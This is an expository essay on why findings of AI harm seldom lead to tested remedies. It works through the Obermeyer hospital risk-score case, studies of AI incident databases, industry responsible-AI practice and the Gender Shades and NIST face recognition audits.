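# Why findings of AI harm so rarely come with workable interventions

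## What makes an intervention against an AI harm workable

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who gets medical care, who gets a job interview and what people see online. A large literature documents how these systems cause harm or might cause it. Much less of it specifies what a particular person or organisation should change, and even less shows that the change works. Most writing about social problems is similarly stronger on diagnosis than on remedy, and people noticed this pattern long before they applied it to AI.

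In a 2011 essay in the New York Times book review, "Why Last Chapters Disappoint", the historian David Greenberg complained that the advice at the end of practically every book analysing a social or political problem is "utopian, banal, unhelpful or out of tune" with what came before (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Last Chapter Problem*). The examples listed in Peter Levine's *why political recommendations often disappoint* include Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906), Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) and Robert Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2000), all famous for the quality of their diagnosis.

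Greenberg's main explanation was the difficulty of the task. An answer to a complex problem has to be sound, practicable and not already obvious, and few answers are all three. People who diagnose problems subtly may also lack the temperament for concrete recommendations. Editors make this worse by expecting a closing chapter of advice. The journalist Michelle Goldberg wrote *Kingdom Coming* (2006) to report on Christian nationalism and felt hardly qualified to propose a political programme, but an editor insisted on one and a reviewer mocked it. Greenberg nonetheless put most of the blame on authors, who immerse themselves in a subject and come to believe that they can solve what nobody else has solved. He conceded, however, that *The Jungle* and *The Feminine Mystique* helped to bring about change by raising awareness, without a ready-made plan.

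Levine thinks the problem lies in the link between a book and its readers. If an author ends by urging people to behave better, the readers are too few to matter and are probably already better motivated than everyone else. If the author calls for legislation, the readers are too few to get it passed. Levine therefore wants authors to ask who will read their work and what those readers can do. John Gardner, for example, directed readers of his 1972 book *In Common Cause* to Common Cause, the American citizens' lobby he founded. He also recruited more than 100,000 members through newspaper advertisements, and the organisation went on to press for campaign finance and government ethics laws. Levine treats a book's advice as a hypothesis that its consequences can prove or disprove.

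Gardner had what evaluators and funders call a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from an activity to its intended outcome. Writing the steps down shows where the chain could break. Gardner's chain ran from advertisements to members, then to pressure on Congress, and then to laws. For a paper about a faulty algorithm, the steps might be that a developer reads the paper and corrects the model, customers install the new version, and people get better treatment as a result.

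Sociologists who study social movements have terms for the same gap. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) distinguish three tasks activists perform when they present an issue. Diagnostic framing identifies what is wrong and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people reasons to join in.

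Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons were a threat, but they disagreed bitterly over whether the main cause was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers themselves. The studies that Benford and Snow review suggest that a movement's diagnosis narrows the remedies its members consider reasonable. They also suggest that alarm alone may not produce action. Disarmament activists who stressed how severe and urgent the danger was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty. Most of this evidence comes from case studies of particular movements, so it shows that these effects occur but gives little indication of how common they are.

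### Definitions and the four questions

A diagnosis is a claim that an AI system causes or will cause a particular harm, with an account of how. An intervention is a change to a system, practice, rule or institution that aims to reduce a harm. It is workable if it specifies who acts and what they do, is within their power, and has a measure that would show whether it worked. "Companies should build fairer algorithms" is not workable because it specifies no action or measure. A workable version would be an instruction to one company to retrain one model on different data and compare error rates before and after. A workable intervention may still fail when someone tries it, as long as the measure would show the failure.

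Once someone has diagnosed an AI harm, the remaining questions are whether anyone proposed a specific intervention, whether anyone tested it, whether the people with the power to adopt it did so, and whether the harm decreased.

The complaint that a harm has "no intervention" can describe four different situations. Perhaps nobody has proposed anything specific, and a remedy still has to be designed. Perhaps a proposal exists but nobody has tried it, so the next step is an experiment. Organisations may decline to use a remedy that did well in tests, because of incentives, money or law. Or the remedy may be in use while the harm continues, in which case either the diagnosis or the remedy was wrong. Design, testing and adoption need not happen in that order, since a legislature can adopt a rule that nobody has tested. Some critics also reject the demand for remedies altogether, because they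 consider identifying a harm a contribution in its own right.

### A worked example: the hospital algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". Patients in these schemes get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other help that is too expensive to offer everyone. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the scheme, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper did not name the manufacturer, but Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

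Outside researchers can seldom see how a commercial algorithm works. Here they had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They could therefore ask whether patients with the same score had the same outcomes. Write *R* for the risk score, *Y* for an outcome, and *B* and *W* for Black and White patients. On the authors' definition the score is unbiased with respect to *Y* if

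E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*],

which means that, at any given score, the average outcome is the same for both groups.

The algorithm came close to passing when *Y* was the next year's medical costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But it failed when *Y* was health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

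The explanation lay in the algorithm's label, the quantity it was trained to predict. Its developers used total medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, but spending also reflects how much care people receive. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to known obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this made no difference because the spending they were predicting already reflected the gap.

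A simulation estimated the size of the problem by replacing the healthier White patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital achieved this result. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm can know in advance, and it counted people flagged for extra care, not people who received it.

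A further experiment came closer to something a developer could do. The team trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label the model predicts | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
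| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Retraining the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, though the share remained well below the simulated 46.5%. The change also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients and better at finding the sickest, so a health system has to decide which of these patients the scheme is for. According to the paper, care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, which favours a label closer to health.

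The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the existing data and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The intervention was fully workable because it had a specific actor, the manufacturer, and a specific action, changing the label. The company already had the necessary data, and the count of excess conditions measured how far the change had worked.

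### What happened after the study

Adoption is harder to establish. In their 2019 paper, Obermeyer and colleagues described rolling out an improved predictor as a goal for a future round of development. Soon after publication, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators wanted Optum to either stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. When the study came out, UnitedHealth had said in a statement that the score was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide enrolment, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

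The hospital's enrolment figures suggest that doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who entered the scheme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while selection by worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%. But these figures come from a single medical centre, and an industry analyst who spoke to Fierce Healthcare asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how that centre used it. Other hospitals may have relied on the score less.

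The study's method spread further than any record of the repaired product. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turned the study into a procedure for other organisations: listing every algorithm in use, comparing what each one predicts with what it ought to predict, retraining or abandoning the biased ones, and making someone senior responsible for further checks. The playbook draws on work with dozens of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and reports the same kind of mismatch elsewhere. Emergency departments, for instance, rank arriving patients partly by the resources each is likely to use, although resource use varies with race and insurance as well as urgency.

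Yet Obermeyer (2024) reported in written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". The statement covers a family of similar products and leaves open whether Optum's relabelled version ever reached hospitals, which the public record does not seem to settle either. Obermeyer proposed giving the task to Medicare, Medicaid and other public programmes, which would set criteria for the algorithms they pay for. Under the proposal, a developer whose product predicts costs should not be able to sell it as a predictor of "health needs". A manufacturer would find such large customers harder to ignore than a published finding.

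The 84% reduction was measured on stored records, so it does not show whether the harm to patients fell. Showing that Black patients got more help would require counting who entered the schemes, by race, before and after hospitals installed a corrected model, and no such count appears to be public. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (Nakagomi, 2026), which uses the case as a worked example, observes that official tools such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment examine systems largely before or at deployment and do not systematically track later effects on different groups' health. It also cites the pulse oximeter, a clip-on device that overestimates blood oxygen in Black patients. That error remained uncorrected for well over a decade after researchers had documented it.

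### Three research communities

The hospital study belongs to AI ethics, whose researchers focus on harms that deployed systems already cause, especially unfair treatment of disadvantaged groups. They write for regulators, affected communities and the organisations that use AI. Their tools include fairness measures, documentation, legal accountability and audits (structured tests of a system or organisation against a stated criterion).

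AI safety grew out of arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine far more capable than people could escape human control, with consequences as severe as extinction. Its researchers write mainly for AI developers, other technical researchers and governments. They work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend), methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and benchmarks (fixed sets of test items for scoring and comparing systems).

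Technology critics are journalists, essayists, former industry employees and scholars who ask what digital products do to attention, work and politics. They address the general public, usually through books, investigations and public testimony, so Greenberg's complaint applies to them most directly.

Collaboration between the ethics and safety communities is uncommon. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. They also describe criticisms of each side's remedies. Engineers object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to guide a change to a model or its training. Critics of AI safety object that researchers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, a habit they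 call "safetywashing". Nobody could test proposals that vague, and benchmarks may measure the wrong thing, much as the hospital algorithm's developers measured spending when they wanted to know about illness.

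## How often reported AI harms lead to interventions

The hospital algorithm is a single, unusually well-documented case, so it is weak evidence of how common remedies are. For broader evidence, researchers have studied public databases of AI incidents, lists of proposed safeguards, and the people who build AI systems. None of these studies follows a large number of harms from the first report to a measured result, but together they show where progress toward a remedy usually stops.

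### What organisations do after an incident

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a direct count. It covers 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of controversies over AI and automation, and sorts the responses to each incident under four goals. One incident could count under several goals. Acknowledgment, which covers public outcry and statements by the party responsible, appeared in 54% of incidents. Attribution, which means investigating the harm or suing over it, appeared in 47%. Reform, which means changing a product, a policy or the law, appeared in 28%, and remedy, which consists of punishment and compensation, appeared in 15%.

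| Response | Goal | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | Acknowledgment | 541 | 51% |
| Public outcry | Acknowledgment | 95 | 9% |
| Investigation | Attribution | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | Attribution | 176 | 17% |
| Fine, criminal charge, ban or dismissal | Remedy | 114 | 11% |
| Compensation | Remedy | 65 | 6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | Reform | 121 | 11% |
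| Change to the AI system's design | Reform | 112 | 11% |
| Change of law or policy | Reform | 79 | 7% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | Reform | 47 | 4% |

The figure for reform is generous because it includes responses that may have changed little. Design changes, discontinuations and changes of law or policy account for at most 238 incidents, or 22%, so the rest of the figure must be removals and recalls, which vary widely in importance. Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped its "Assertive" driving mode after regulators raised concerns, but other companies took down the offending content and left the system as it was. A new law would also count as reform whatever it achieved, including one like New York City's rule on hiring software, which requires employers to publish audits but not to act on the findings.

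Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes, generally at their own discretion and without outside oversight. They issued public statements more than four times as often as they made design changes. In the data, people harmed by the systems mostly file complaints and lawsuits, and almost never help decide what should change.

Some incidents led to both remedy and reform, so the share that led to at least one of them is between 28% and 43%. Yet at an earlier stage, Xiao and colleagues had picked out by hand 671 incidents (63%) with tangible follow-up, to get good examples for building their categories. They counted any outcome "beyond verbal communication", which included refunds, redesigned products and changes of staff or policy, but also "consequential investigations". An incident that led only to a serious government inquiry would therefore be among the 671 without counting as remedy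 or reform. More than 200 incidents must be of roughly this kind, unless the later coding missed remedies that the human readers had seen. The researchers do not reconcile the two figures. An investigation changes nothing by itself, so the range of 28% to 43% is the better guide to how often an intervention followed.

That range depends on how GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, classified the incidents. The researchers gave the model the summary and linked news articles for each incident. It first extracted who had done what, then judged whether the text explicitly mentioned each of the ten responses. Human coders checked 20 cases per response, half with the response and half without, and agreed with the model 87% of the time. Accuracy was 95% for lawsuits, punishments and changes of law or policy, but 80% for design changes and compensation.

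Samples of 20 are too small to correct the totals. If the model overlooked a design change in just one in ten of the 948 incidents where it reported none, it would have missed about 95, nearly as many as the 112 it found. News coverage also biases the results in both directions. Journalists favour prominent cases, in which companies probably feel the most pressure to respond, but they seldom hear about quiet internal fixes and may lose interest before a court or legislature acts.

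A larger dataset gives a more encouraging figure, but it is a share of news articles, not of incidents. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 articles from AIAAC and two other incident databases. They used GPT-5-mini to extract any response that an article mentioned, and found at least one in 6,893 articles, or 71%. If fifty newspapers cover one scandal, the same recall can be counted fifty times, while an obscure failure that nobody fixed may be counted only once.

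The model also counted companies' statements as mitigations. From a Daily Mail article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, it listed not only the removal of more than 50 channels but also YouTube's apology and its assurance that it acts quickly on inappropriate content.

To classify these responses, Popchanovska and colleagues started from a taxonomy that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built from policy documents and risk frameworks. The MIT researchers tried using language models to extract safeguards from the documents, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted items, so people did the work instead (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*). Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 of their own machine-labelled texts by hand but published no accuracy rate.

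Two-fifths of the 23,994 labels that Popchanovska and colleagues assigned did not fit the MIT taxonomy, so they added new categories, including legal enforcement, restrictions on systems, and "Avoidance and Denial". The last covers organisations that reject responsibility, dispute that any harm occurred or refuse to take content down. Popchanovska and colleagues describe such conduct as a way of limiting liability instead of reducing the harm. The policy documents contained nothing similar, presumably because they listed what organisations ought to do.

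A count of "responses" can therefore include refusals to intervene. Similarly, the 54% of incidents that Xiao and colleagues place under "acknowledgment" include some in which the company acknowledged nothing, because their category of statements includes denials. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

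### Why organisations withdraw an algorithm

Discontinuation is the rarest and most drastic response in the table. It is also easy to specify, because a system's owner can switch it off and outsiders can usually tell whether this has happened. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, 24 of which had ended in withdrawal. The researchers chose cases for their variety and documentation, so the 4% among AIAAIC incidents is a better indication of how often withdrawal happens than 24 out of 40.

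Johnson and colleagues divide the path to withdrawal into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Campaigners often had to repeat the earlier phases. In Arkansas, a new algorithm sharply reduced the hours of home care that some disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One of them asked the state to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessments. No official could explain the cuts. The state resisted for three years, until pressure from patients, lawyers and journalists and a state court ruling ended the algorithm's use.

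Other owners abandoned their systems within hours of a harm coming to light. The study links such differences to public awareness of the system, the visibility of the criticism, the applicable regulations and how the algorithm worked. Correctly identifying a harm was not enough to get a system withdrawn. Critics of Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash transfers in Jordan, had also made their case in public, but the system was still running when the study appeared.

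These explanations rest on public sources, so they may miss financial reasons that an owner never disclosed. The timelines also end when a harmful system is withdrawn, so they don't show whether people fared better under whatever replaced it.

### The supply of proposals

Reform is uncommon even though many mitigations have been proposed. Saeri and colleagues collected 831 of them from just 13 documents, which governments, standards bodies and research organisations published between 2023 and 2025. A companion project, the MIT AI Risk Repository, contains more than 1,600 descriptions of risks. These totals don't show what share of the risks has a remedy, because both depend on how finely the source documents divide up their subject, and one safeguard may address dozens of risks or none.

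A more serious problem is that many of the 831 entries do not specify which risk they address. A proposal without a stated risk is not yet workable, because nobody can choose a measure that would show whether it worked. The two largest groups, testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125), consist largely of ways to find and handle problems, and leave the fix to be decided later. Technical safeguards make up 12% of the catalogue, and only nine entries are methods for aligning models.

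Even the popular items can be vague. All 13 documents recommend risk management, but they define it differently or not at all. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest figure for any practice in the survey. A few proposals, such as "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", did not fit any of the catalogue's categories. Most of the documents also address the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and are less useful to a hospital or state agency that has bought a flawed product.

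Saeri and colleagues included only proposals that met their definition of a mitigation, an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but their taxonomy of these mitigations "does not evaluate their effectiveness, cost, or interaction effects". Nobody appears to have measured what share of the 831 proposals has evidence of effect.

### Remedies inside companies

The people expected to apply these proposals also find them too general. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of industry practitioners who work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 100 of the studies reported that the available tools, guidelines and policies were too abstract for everyday engineering decisions. Only 19 proposed a new tool, guideline or policy for a particular application,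 industry or stage of development.

The review does record progress. Before 2023, developers often discovered bias by accident or tested for it because one colleague cared. More recent studies describe in-house testing procedures, dedicated jobs and wider use of documentation and fairness software. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Most of the evidence compares different groups of people at different times. A follow-up study by Vaast is more convincing because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported that AI ethics was now treated as more important.

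The money, time and authority to act on reported harms have not kept pace. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products, and a similar number found that the staff responsible lacked expertise or training. Better software cannot provide a budget or delay a launch, and most existing tools only evaluate a model's outputs.

Practitioners can also misuse the tools they adopt. In an earlier study by Deng, some tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. The developers of the hospital algorithm had similarly left out race, and the bias remained. In another study in the review, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then cited selected results as proof that a model was fair.

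Deng and colleagues warn that companies may set up committees, documents and review procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing any product. The studies they reviewed cannot show how often this happens. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews can show that a team uses a checklist and considers it helpful, but finding out whether the checklist makes the product less harmful would require comparing the team with similar teams that do not use it.

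The figure of two leaves out purely technical experiments, such as the relabelling of the hospital algorithm, because the review excluded papers that built or tested a tool without involving practitioners. The corpus also contains little on generative AI and only nine papers with participants from Asia. But evidence is still lacking on the question that matters to a company, which is whether its own staff, under ordinary deadlines, would produce a safer system with a given intervention than without it. Deng and colleagues conclude that researchers have documented the obstacles well enough and should turn to building interventions and testing them in practice.

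### What technical researchers test

Technical papers contain many tests of remedies, but few of these tests take place where people encounter the system. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), slightly more than the 1,213 ethics papers in 2025.

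The focus of safety research also changed. In 2020, 55.9% of safety papers aimed to understand models, mostly by inspecting their internal workings. By 2025, 32.5% did. Over the same period, the share of papers on attacking, defending or constraining models grew from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are unstable because they are based on only 34 papers. The number of papers on understanding models still grew, from 19 to about 417, but the other work grew faster, along with the public use of chatbots.

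Only part of this growth is a move from diagnosis to intervention. The expanding groups contain 1,206 papers over the six years. About a third of these, 422, concern red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately attack a model to expose its weaknesses. A successful attack reveals a problem that somebody else has to fix. Another 522 papers propose changes to a system, either through training methods meant to align models or through safeguards around them.

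Ethics research has been more stable. Over the whole period, 42% of its papers were on fairness and discrimination, 23% on privacy and surveillance, and about 4% each on auditing and governance.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

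Automated metrics are useful for quickly comparing two versions of a model. A safeguard that blocks more attacks on a benchmark has passed a limited test, as the relabelled hospital algorithm did on stored records. The test doesn't measure whether fewer people are harmed, which depends on how they use the product and what attackers try next.

Silva's figures come from language models that classified papers by title and abstract, so they would miss a trial described only in a paper's main text. The least reliable step was deciding whether safety or ethics was among a paper's main aims. A second model agreed in 85% of cases, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The data also leave out workshops, journals and company reports, where developers may describe what happened after they changed a product. Still, the shares for deployed systems are so low that moderate errors would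 not change the overall conclusion.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier survey of people affiliated with the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Respondents generally thought that the field's work had led to less deployment and less wider impact than they had expected. However, only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to do so.

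### Where the answer is most often no

Researchers propose many interventions, though many are too vague to test. Technical researchers do run tests, mostly on benchmarks, but interventions are adopted less often. According to Xiao and colleagues' figures, at least 57% of incidents led to no recorded remedy or reform, which supports the premise that interventions are the exception.

The least common result of a reported AI harm is evidence that the harm fell. Such evidence requires measurements of the harm in real use before and after the change, and usually a comparison group to rule out other causes. Incident databases record that a company redesigned a product or a government passed a law, but they do not count the injuries, wrongful refusals or false arrests that followed. In most cases, nobody has checked whether the harm fell. A remedy that worked can therefore look the same in the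 public record as one that failed, and the next organisation with a similar problem has little basis for choosing between them.

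## Unequal error rates in facial analysis software

Incident records seldom show whether a company's fix worked. Facial analysis software is a partial exception, because researchers measured several products' error rates, told the companies, and later tested the same products again. The products had improved greatly, but the effect on people whom the police wrongly suspect is much harder to trace, partly because the police were using a different kind of software from the kind the researchers tested.

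### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product labeled a photographed face "male" or "female". The companies sold this function to software developers, and the product documentation gave no accuracy figures for it on existing benchmarks.

Those benchmarks would have been a poor guide anyway, because darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one and 7.4% in another. A product could fail on most of them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick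 scale of skin colour. The researchers treated the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, then split each group by sex. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark.

| Error rate, spring 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
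| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products' overall accuracy of 88% to 94% hid these gaps. Image quality could have explained them, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and included many people of both skin groups. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, because the software may have learned from too few examples of the facial shapes or hairstyles common among these women.

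Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising them. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. In verification, it compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport. In identification, it compares one photograph with a whole gallery, such as a police force's mugshots, and returns possible matches. Either task can produce a missed match, which locks someone out of their phone or lets a suspect go unnoticed, or a false match, which can make an innocent person a suspect. Buolamwini and Gebru did not test either task and left both to future research.

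### Notice, publication and retest

The audit followed a procedure from computer security, in which researchers warn a manufacturer about a flaw before they announce it. On December 19, 2017, the three companies received the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on February 9, 2018, and a conference presentation followed two weeks later. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

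Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the first audit's benchmark on August 21, 2018, and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
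| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The three named companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points without becoming less accurate overall. This intervention was fully workable because the companies controlled the software and the benchmark could measure whether a new version was better.

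The comparison between named and unnamed companies falls short of a controlled experiment because it lacks a baseline for the unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had run the benchmark on them in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.7% and 6.6%, were within the range of the named companies' rates a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two at random. They chose Amazon because it promoted its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so it already knew about that audit.

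The companies' announcements are better evidence that the audit caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they released their updates, and errors fell most for the group the audit had singled out, although lighter-skinned men had almost no errors to begin with. The companies did not have the benchmark's images, so they could not train their software on them. IBM built a replica of the benchmark and reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

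The audit very probably prompted the updates, but the design cannot separate the effect of public naming from the effects of the private warning, the press coverage or competition among the three companies. IBM had its new version ready in time for the conference presentation, so its engineers presumably started work before the newspaper article appeared, and a private warning with a publication date may have been enough to prompt them.

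### Improvement on the audited task

Amazon's results provide a second, rougher test of whether naming a company in an audit leads it to improve. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) evaluated Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that earlier audits had not covered, in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The gap in gender classification accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's gap had been 31 points in the 2018 test. Celebrity portraits may be easier to classify than the parliamentary ones used earlier, so Amazon's two figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference in photographs would not explain why Clarifai did so much worse on the same images.

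The products could also estimate age. Microsoft's and Amazon's had gaps of about 29 points on this task, and again did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders publicly test them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on gender. Age is harder to estimate (Amazon's software came within eight years only 58% of the time), which leaves more room for gaps, and no earlier measurement existed to show whether the gaps had narrowed.

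Raji and colleagues also doubt that gender classification was worth perfecting, since even accurate software can reinforce stereotypes and has no category for non-binary people. The remedy also raised a problem of consent, because IBM diversified its data by collecting faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Whether the finding extends to face matching

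*What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, updated in July 2026 by the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, objects that campaigners treat the *Gender Shades* audit as proof that face recognition misidentifies dark-skinned women a third of the time. The audit tested 2017 versions of software that classifies faces by gender, not software that matches faces to identify people.

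The first part of this objection is correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, made the same point when it examined matching directly. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, mostly mugshots and pictures from visa, immigration and border records. Rates of missed matches usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, while rates of false matches often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times as common among women as among men.

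Some algorithms did not follow this pattern. Several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, presumably because their developers trained them on more of those faces. Some of the most accurate search algorithms, including one from Idemia, showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. The industry association emphasises these results. A police force could reasonably have insisted on such a product as early as 2019.

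More recent measurements still show large differences. NIST's testers compared good-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth for the table in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. They set each algorithm's threshold, the similarity score above which it declares a match, so that about one comparison in 33,000 overall would produce a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published in 2026, summarises the results. In the ten best systems, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The best system wrongly matched two West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, compared with one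 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

Those rates matter more in a search than in a single comparison. If a search compares a woman's portrait separately with each photograph in a gallery that contains 10,000 other women from her group, a rate of one in 50 would produce about 200 false matches. At the men's rate, a search against 10,000 comparable men would produce fewer than one on average.

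The industry association responds with newer NIST figures, from June 2026. Among the 60 leading algorithms, accuracy on American mugshots ranged only from 99.7% to 99.8% across Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and white men had the lowest accuracy. But these figures measure how often an algorithm recognises two photographs of the same person when its overall false match rate is one in a million. They do not show how the false matches are distributed across groups. If an algorithm tends to give high similarity scores to faces from one group, that group will have fewer missed matches and more false ones. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier study of American mugshots that found this pattern for African Americans compared with white people.

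The association's doubts about the visa photographs are more convincing. An applicant who uses two names will appear in the records as two people, so a correct match will count as a false one. The association blames Somali data for much of the difference reported in 2019, and NIST has since excluded that data. Other mislabelled records may still inflate the ratios. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that in practice the company finds differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. The size of the gap in everyday use is uncertain.

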